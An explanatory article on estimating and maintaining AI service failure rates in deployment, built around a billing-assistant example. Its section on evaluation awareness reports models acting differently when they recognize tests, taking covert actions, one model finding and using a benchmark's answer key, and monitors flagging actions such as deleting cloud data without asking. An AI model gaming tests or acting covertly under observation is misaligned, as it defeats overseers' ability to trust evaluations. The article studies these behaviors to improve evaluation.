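The billing company could keep the replay but have the judge compare each reply with the customer's records and the policy. Wrong answers are much more common than most of the misbehavior OpenAI tracks, so the company would need fewer conversations. Estimating a failure rate of 2.28% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 4,300 replies, compared with about 284,000 for a rate of 35 in 100,000.

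Replaying a single reply works better for balance questions than for disputes. If the old assistant's first message in a dispute asked for a receipt, the new one has to continue from there, even if it would have resolved the dispute at once. Conversations with households also wouldn't predict how the new model serves businesses. OpenAI made its predictions for successive models with broadly similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on the results when a new model can do very different things.

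A company can simulate whole conversations by having a language model play the customer. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, did this for a support agent at the bank Nubank, grading faults such as mishandled card replacements. Across four versions of the agent, simulated and real failure scores correlated at 0.74. With so few versions, a correlation that high would arise by chance about one time in eight. For one version, the simulated score was 56% and the real one 44%. The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. Only 22% wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

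Such a simulation can still help engineers choose what to try next. Nubank used simulated customers to refine a successor to the agent, then tested it on real customers. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points. Taking the final figure from a live test is safer when the simulated rates are this far off.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

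Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The model in the experiment took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

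Ordinary tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

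These figures show that a model can spot a test when asked, but not how often it thinks about being tested unprompted. In real use, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people would grade or monitor it in 0.12% of conversations. In ordinary tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76% and was highest in tests for scheming and cheating. On every measure, the rate in the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

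Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$\text{ED}=p_T-p_D ,$$

where $p_T$ is how often a behavior occurs in test-like contexts and $p_D$ is how often it occurs on the same tasks in contexts like real use. Suppose the billing assistant reads contracts more carefully when a request looks like an exam question, and fails on 6% of disputes in tests but on 9% of the same disputes from customers. The differential is −3 points. Giving disputes more or less weight can't correct this, because the 6% is itself wrong for customers. We could treat the signs of a test as part of the input, but reweighting would then fail for lack of overlap, since the company has no tests without those signs to give more weight to.

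Averaging more results doesn't help either. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always shows a behavior in tests and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both models average 50% over an equal mix of the two contexts, so telling them apart requires measuring each context separately.

What a test result still supports depends on the kind of claim.

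| Claim based on a test | What remains valid if behavior differs in use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | Valid for the test conditions, but gives no rate in use |
| It does this at most this often | Valid if the test makes the behavior at least as common as it is in use |
| It does this at a certain rate | Weakened to a range, or to a one-sided limit if the direction of the difference is known |
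| It does this less often than a set limit | May be false in use, even if the model passed the test easily |

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim as weakened until someone measures the differential. In their example of a failed limit, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If the differential is −20 points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use, which is over the limit. The billing company has less room for error, because its assistant fails on 1% of balance questions in tests and the business threshold is 2%. Its claim to meet the threshold is false if the failure rate is more than one point higher in use than in tests.

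The risk that test recognition will distort results is greatest for behavior a model can suppress, such as deception. An assistant that doesn't know a tax rule won't learn it by noticing a test, but recognizing a test can raise a model's score in other ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

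*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists more realistic tests among the possible remedies for models recognizing that they are being tested. Replaying real conversations can make tests more realistic, but newer models may still recognize the replay as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so Astra's higher rate in the replay may partly reflect differences between models. A judge asked to pick out the real run chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was close to the original but still distinguishable.

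In this replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. The reduction was about 57% after excluding tasks where either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness of the test doesn't explain it. The monitor could not exclude tasks where a model recognized the test without writing it down.

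## Stating the claim and knowing when it expires

A failure rate is useful to other people only if they know what it covers. The advertisement "97.7% reliable" omits this information. A claim that someone else could check includes the service configuration, the users and their operational profile, the unit of task, what counts as a failure and how severe it is, the judge, the threshold, the confidence level, the period of validity, and the changes that void the claim.

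Zhao's customer-support example, with its 2.5% limit on serious failures, has this form. The decision to accept the service applies to one version of it and to customers with a stated operational profile. It lasts until a review date, or until the service, the users, the scoring rules or the judge changes. The service can recommend passing a customer to a human but can't change the customer's account, which limits the damage from a wrong answer.

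The billing company could write two claims of this kind. Its business claim can cover only balance questions, because the full business service has a failure rate of 8.7%, far above the 2% threshold. Suppose the company has now run the test it still needed, on 1,000 business balance questions, and ten failed.

| Part | Household claim | Business claim |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Version 14 of the assistant: model, prompt, settings, documents, tools and filters | The same version, answering balance questions only |
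| Users and profile | Household customers: 80% balance, 18% disputes, 2% tax | Business customers with a balance question |
| Task | One conversation, until the customer gets an answer, goes to a clerk or leaves | One question and its reply |
| Failure | A wrong answer, or a missing reason or appeal deadline in a dispute; going to a clerk is acceptable | A wrong balance, or the balance of the wrong account |
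| Severe failure | Showing another customer's data: none in 2,000 tests, so below 0.15% | The same: none in 1,000 tests, so below 0.3% |
| Judge | Billing staff, using the March scoring rules | The same |
| Threshold and confidence | Below 5%, with 95% confidence | Below 2%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 46 failures in 2,000 tests: 2.3%, upper bound 2.9% | 10 failures in 1,000 tests: 1%, upper bound 1.7% |
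| Valid until | August 31 | August 31 |
| Void if | The service or scoring rules change, or tax exceeds 8% of requests | The service or scoring rules change, or typical accounts become more complex |

The 8% limit comes from the evidence about tax questions. Only 40 of the household tests concerned tax, so the true failure rate on tax could be as high as 36%. If tax questions rose to 8% of requests by replacing balance questions, a 36% failure rate on them would bring the overall failure rate to 4.7%, just under the threshold. The review date is more of a judgment call, meant to protect against changes that nobody noticed or thought to list.

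Nobody has validated Zhao's whole method in real use. Zhao leaves for future research whether independent assessors would interpret such a claim the same way. A company can check this on a small scale by asking two people to apply the failure definition separately to the same 50 conversations. If they disagree on many, the company should rewrite the definition before counting failures.

### Other ways to report an evaluation

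Pan and colleagues draw their three requirements (a failure definition, operating conditions and evidence) as a triangle. The operating conditions resemble an operational profile but also include the tools the system relies on, the changes its operators expect, and possible attacks. The triangle itself doesn't require a threshold or a confidence level, so two companies could both meet its requirements and still disagree about whether the same result is good enough.

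Pan and colleagues also define failure more strictly. For systems that generate their reasoning, they count a correct answer as a failure if it follows invalid reasoning. If the assistant reached the right balance by adding the wrong payments, its answer would be a success under the household claim above but a failure under their definition. Their definition may be better for an agent that acts on its reasoning, but it produces a different failure rate.

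The company first has to find out which failures matter to the people involved. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes doing this before choosing any metric. Evaluators interview the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system, then write a "Context Brief" covering the workflow, its pressures, and what the evaluation needs to observe. In the paper's invented example, a rail operator uses AI to rank job applicants. Staff are short of time and tend to trust the top-ranked names, so evaluators need to know how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides, which tests of the ranking model alone can't show.

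At the billing company, such interviews might reveal that bookkeepers have stopped checking the assistant's answers. The brief would not settle how many errors are acceptable. Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the process in a real deployment, and they warn that many organizations lack the skills or documents it requires.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a format for reporting benchmark results that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run in one record. The record shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. They applied the format to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The typical benchmark had 10.7%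 of the documentation they looked for.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% tolerance about half the time. The format includes a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded, but it was empty for every benchmark. Reporting this is voluntary, so developers may keep such records without sharing them, but readers can't tell which results are out of date. Even a complete card would describe only a benchmark result, so the billing company would have to add its users, threshold and review date.

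### Can anyone make a claim about open-ended chat?

Both billing claims depend on an operational profile. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify one for open-ended chat. An evaluator can write down a probability distribution over possible messages, but future users may not follow it, because what they type depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's previous replies. If nobody can justify the link between test conversations and future ones, an average score doesn't guarantee future performance.

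They respond to this difficulty by limiting the claim. A bounded workflow, such as answering balance questions from account records, may have a pattern of use that evaluators can measure and defend. Outside such workflows, evaluators can test particular scenarios and make narrower claims about them. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require that a claim state the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions it covers.

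The criticism is strong against a promise to an individual user, whose conversations may look nothing like the average, but weaker against a forecast for a large service. OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations suggests that changes in what users wrote would have thrown its worst GPT-5.4 prediction off by a factor of only about 2.5. A claim such as "last month's users encountered this failure in about one conversation in 500, and we expect a similar rate next month" is therefore reasonable as long as someone keeps checking it. Bounded uses need checking too, because customers who get good answers about their balance may start asking the assistant about tax.

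### Random audits and complaints

After release, the company can have staff grade a random sample of real conversations. Complaints cost less to collect, but they come only from customers who notice a problem and report it. Zhao warns that a model of user feedback has to account for this selection.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 household conversations a month and fails in 228 of them. If 15% of customers who get a wrong answer complain, and 0.5% of those who get a right one also complain, the company receives about 83 complaints, more than half about right answers. If the number of failures doubled, complaints would rise by only 40%. A new one-click complaint button could increase complaints by more than that without any change in the assistant. Customers may not complain about the most convincing wrong answers.

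Complaints still help the company find faults, especially rare and serious ones that a random sample would probably miss. The company should investigate each complaint and use the random audits to estimate the failure rate.

### Missing denominators

A count of failures also needs a record of how much people used the service. In the example, households would experience more failures than businesses using the full service (228 versus 87), but the household service is much more reliable because its failures are spread over 10,000 conversations rather than 1,000.

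For example, companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report "disengagements", which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, not crashes. Pan and colleagues analyzed such reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Approximate miles | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2% |
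| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate. Its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements occurred independently at a steadily changing rate. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement was not statistically significant. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained significant.

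Dividing disengagements by miles driven doesn't make the companies comparable. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the companies chose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that California never intended the reports as a ranking. A company that tests on difficult streets may have more disengagements per mile than one that stays on empty roads. Federal crash reports are no better for comparing companies, because they don't include mileage, some crashes appear twice, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash.

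Lin and colleagues recommend an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators specify what they are comparing, how much each system was used and under what conditions, and how failures came to be recorded. They also note that the operator usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Outsiders can check the operator's conclusions only if it discloses its methods, and ideally it would also let someone repeat the analysis. The billing company should log the kind and service version of every conversation from the first day, since it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

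### Failures that come to light later

Some failures take months to appear. A customer may only learn that a tax answer was wrong when the tax office writes to her. Suppose 20% of tax answers are wrong and half of the errors are discovered within six months. Answers from six months ago then seem to have a failure rate of 10%, and last week's answers seem almost perfect. A chart of known errors by the month of the answer would always show a recent improvement, even if the true failure rate stayed at 20%.

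The company can avoid this by comparing answers of the same age, for example by counting the errors discovered within six months of each answer. This comparison is fair only if people keep discovering errors at the same speed. To find problems sooner, the company can have a tax specialist grade a random sample of answers each week without waiting for the tax office.

### A sequential test

Suppose the company audits household conversations to find out whether the failure rate has risen from 2.28% to the 5% threshold. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the rise. If it graded a single batch, it would need about 370 conversations. A test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s usually needs fewer, because the auditor grades conversations one at a time and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

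The auditor keeps a score that starts at zero. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable the results would be at a 5% failure rate than at 2.28%. Each conversation changes it by

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.0228}=+0.785\ \text{ for a failure},\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.9772}=-0.028\ \text{ for a success}.$$

The auditor raises the alarm when the score reaches $\ln(0.90/0.05)=2.89$ and concludes that the rate has not risen to 5% when the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95)=-2.25$. The audit continues while the score is between these values. The table shows the rule as counts.

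| Failures so far | Raise the alarm if they occur within | Conclude there was no such rise after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 conversations |
| 2 | – | 138 conversations |
| 4 | 12 conversations | 196 conversations |
| 6 | 70 conversations | 253 conversations |
| 8 | 128 conversations | 311 conversations |

At a true rate of 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.0124 per conversation. The test ends at the upper line 90% of the time and at the lower line 10% of the time, so the average final score is about 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25, or 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0124 gives an average test length of about 190 conversations. If the rate is still 2.28%, the average is about 206. This standard approximation ignores that the last failure usually carries the score past the upper line, and the real averages are closer to 210.

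These numbers hold only if staff grade every conversation correctly. With the language-model judge described earlier, which catches 80% of failures and flags 3% of successes, a rise from 2.28% to 5% would appear as a rise from 4.8% to 6.9%. Detecting that would take about 560 conversations. The test also assumes that failures are independent, so one outdated policy document that causes four failures in a morning can set off the alarm. That alarm may be a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the long-run rate is 5%.

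Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision. If the company audits ten conversations a day and starts a new test after each result, it will complete about 17 tests a year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, the chance of at least one that year is 58%. For continuous monitoring, engineers often use a CUSUM chart, which has the same scoring but never lets the score fall below zero, so a long run of successes can't delay the response to a new problem. With an alarm at a score of 4, the company would get a false alarm roughly once in 7,000 conversations, or about every two years. It would detect a rise in the failure rate to 5% after about 260 conversations, or 26 days, and more audits per day would shorten that delay. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the test according to how much harm false alarms and delays would cause.

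### The service, the users or the judge

An alarm shows only that the measured failure rate has probably risen. The service may have got worse, its users may have submitted harder tasks, or the judge may have become stricter. Zhao recommends recording the versions of the scoring rules and the judge separately from the service's version, because a change to either can alter the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

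All three causes can produce the same rise in the household figures, from 2.28% to about 3.5%.

| Cause | Example | Measured rates for balance, disputes and tax | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | A new prompt makes dispute answers worse | 1%, 13%, 20% | The new version does worse than the old one on the same requests |
| Users | The mix changes to 72% balance, 20% disputes and 8% tax | 1%, 6%, 20% | The mix has changed, but the rate for each kind has not |
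| Judge | The judge wrongly flags another 1.3% of successes | 2.3%, 7.2%, 21% | The judge gives stored replies different grades from before |

To tell these apart, the company should keep a few hundred old requests and replies. It can test the judge by having the current judge grade the old replies again, and test the service by running the old requests through the current service with the account data and documents from that time. If both results are unchanged, the company should compare the recent mix of requests with the earlier one. Customers can also bring harder requests of the same kind, which raises the rate for that kind even though the service still handles the old requests well.

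All of these checks can miss a change in the law. If the government changes a tax rule, the assistant may give the same answer as last year, and that answer will still match the old answer key. Someone who knows the current rules has to review the key.

Causes can also occur together or cancel out. If the company improves the assistant just as more customers ask about tax, the overall rate may stay the same and no alarm will sound. The company should therefore check the versions and the mix of questions on a schedule, as well as after an alarm.

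Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to decide in advance who can suspend a system and how they will reconsider the decisions it affected. If the assistant has been giving wrong tax answers since June, fixing it in September doesn't help the customers who already relied on those answers. The company should use its logs to find and contact those customers.

### Reliability as a trajectory

A yearly average can hide periods when the service was unacceptable. An assistant that fails on 1.6% of household tasks for ten months and 5.7% for two months has the same average as one that fails on 2.28% all year, assuming equal use each month. But the first is over the 5% threshold for two months.

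Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, therefore measure how much reliability changes from one period to the next. They studied a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, using about 1.35 million loans and yearly results from 2010 to 2018. For year $t$, let $A_t$ be the model's AUROC and $C_t$ its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Over $T$ years, the volatility is

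$$V=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(|A_t-A_{t-1}|+|C_t-C_{t-1}|\bigr).$$

They compared four ways of maintaining the model. In their scheme, retraining costs 5 units and recalibrating costs 1. Recalibrating adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Volatility | 95% interval for volatility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.032 | 0.033 to 0.078 | 0 |
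| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.042 | 0.036 to 0.118 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.031 | 0.028 to 0.066 | 45 |
| Update when the data shift | 0.641 | 0.029 | 0.026 to 0.069 | 12 |

The last policy needed only one retraining and two recalibrations. It had the lowest volatility and cost about a quarter as much as yearly retraining. Recalibrating every year improved average calibration but made it fluctuate more, so frequent maintenance can make a system less steady.

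The evidence for the selective policy is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds for updating using results from the same nine years. They calculated the intervals by resampling years, which scrambles their order. That probably explains why the interval for the model they never updated doesn't include its own estimate. They also assume that each year's defaults are known before the next year's decisions, although a loan can default years after the lender issues it.

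Volatility also can't replace a failure rate, because a model that is equally bad every year has zero volatility and one that improves sharply has high volatility. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only changes for the worse, yearly retraining did best. The billing company could instead plot its monthly failure rate with a confidence interval, and mark the 5% threshold and each version change on the same chart.

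### How law and standards fix the setting

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's legal duties depend partly on the setting it intends for its system. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. So a provider that tests a system on one group and advertises it to another widens the purpose its evidence must support.

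The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. They must also declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions and keep it at a level appropriate to that purpose throughout the systems' lifetime. After release, providers must collect and analyze performance data, a duty the Act calls post-market monitoring. A substantial change that the original assessment did not foresee requires a new assessment.

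These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A billing assistant that only explains charges would probably not be high-risk.

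Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration finalized in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes may still need a new review.

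The billing company could borrow this idea, because otherwise its claim would expire the next time a policy document was updated. It could list routine document updates as planned changes and require staff to test 420 new household conversations after each one. If at most 13 failed, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was still below 5%. A service that still failed on 2.28% of conversations would pass about 90% of the time. A new language model would be outside the plan and need a full assessment.

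NIST's approach is voluntary and leaves more to each organization. In August 2026 it published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. According to Pan and colleagues, its four stages are setting objectives, designing an evaluation for the context, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence. Each organization ends up with a set of test events and tools it has chosen for its own goals. NIST took comments until October 6, including on how to define basic terms such as "testing" and "validation". Companies that use the same method may therefore measure different things, so a customer comparing their results would need to see each company's full claim.
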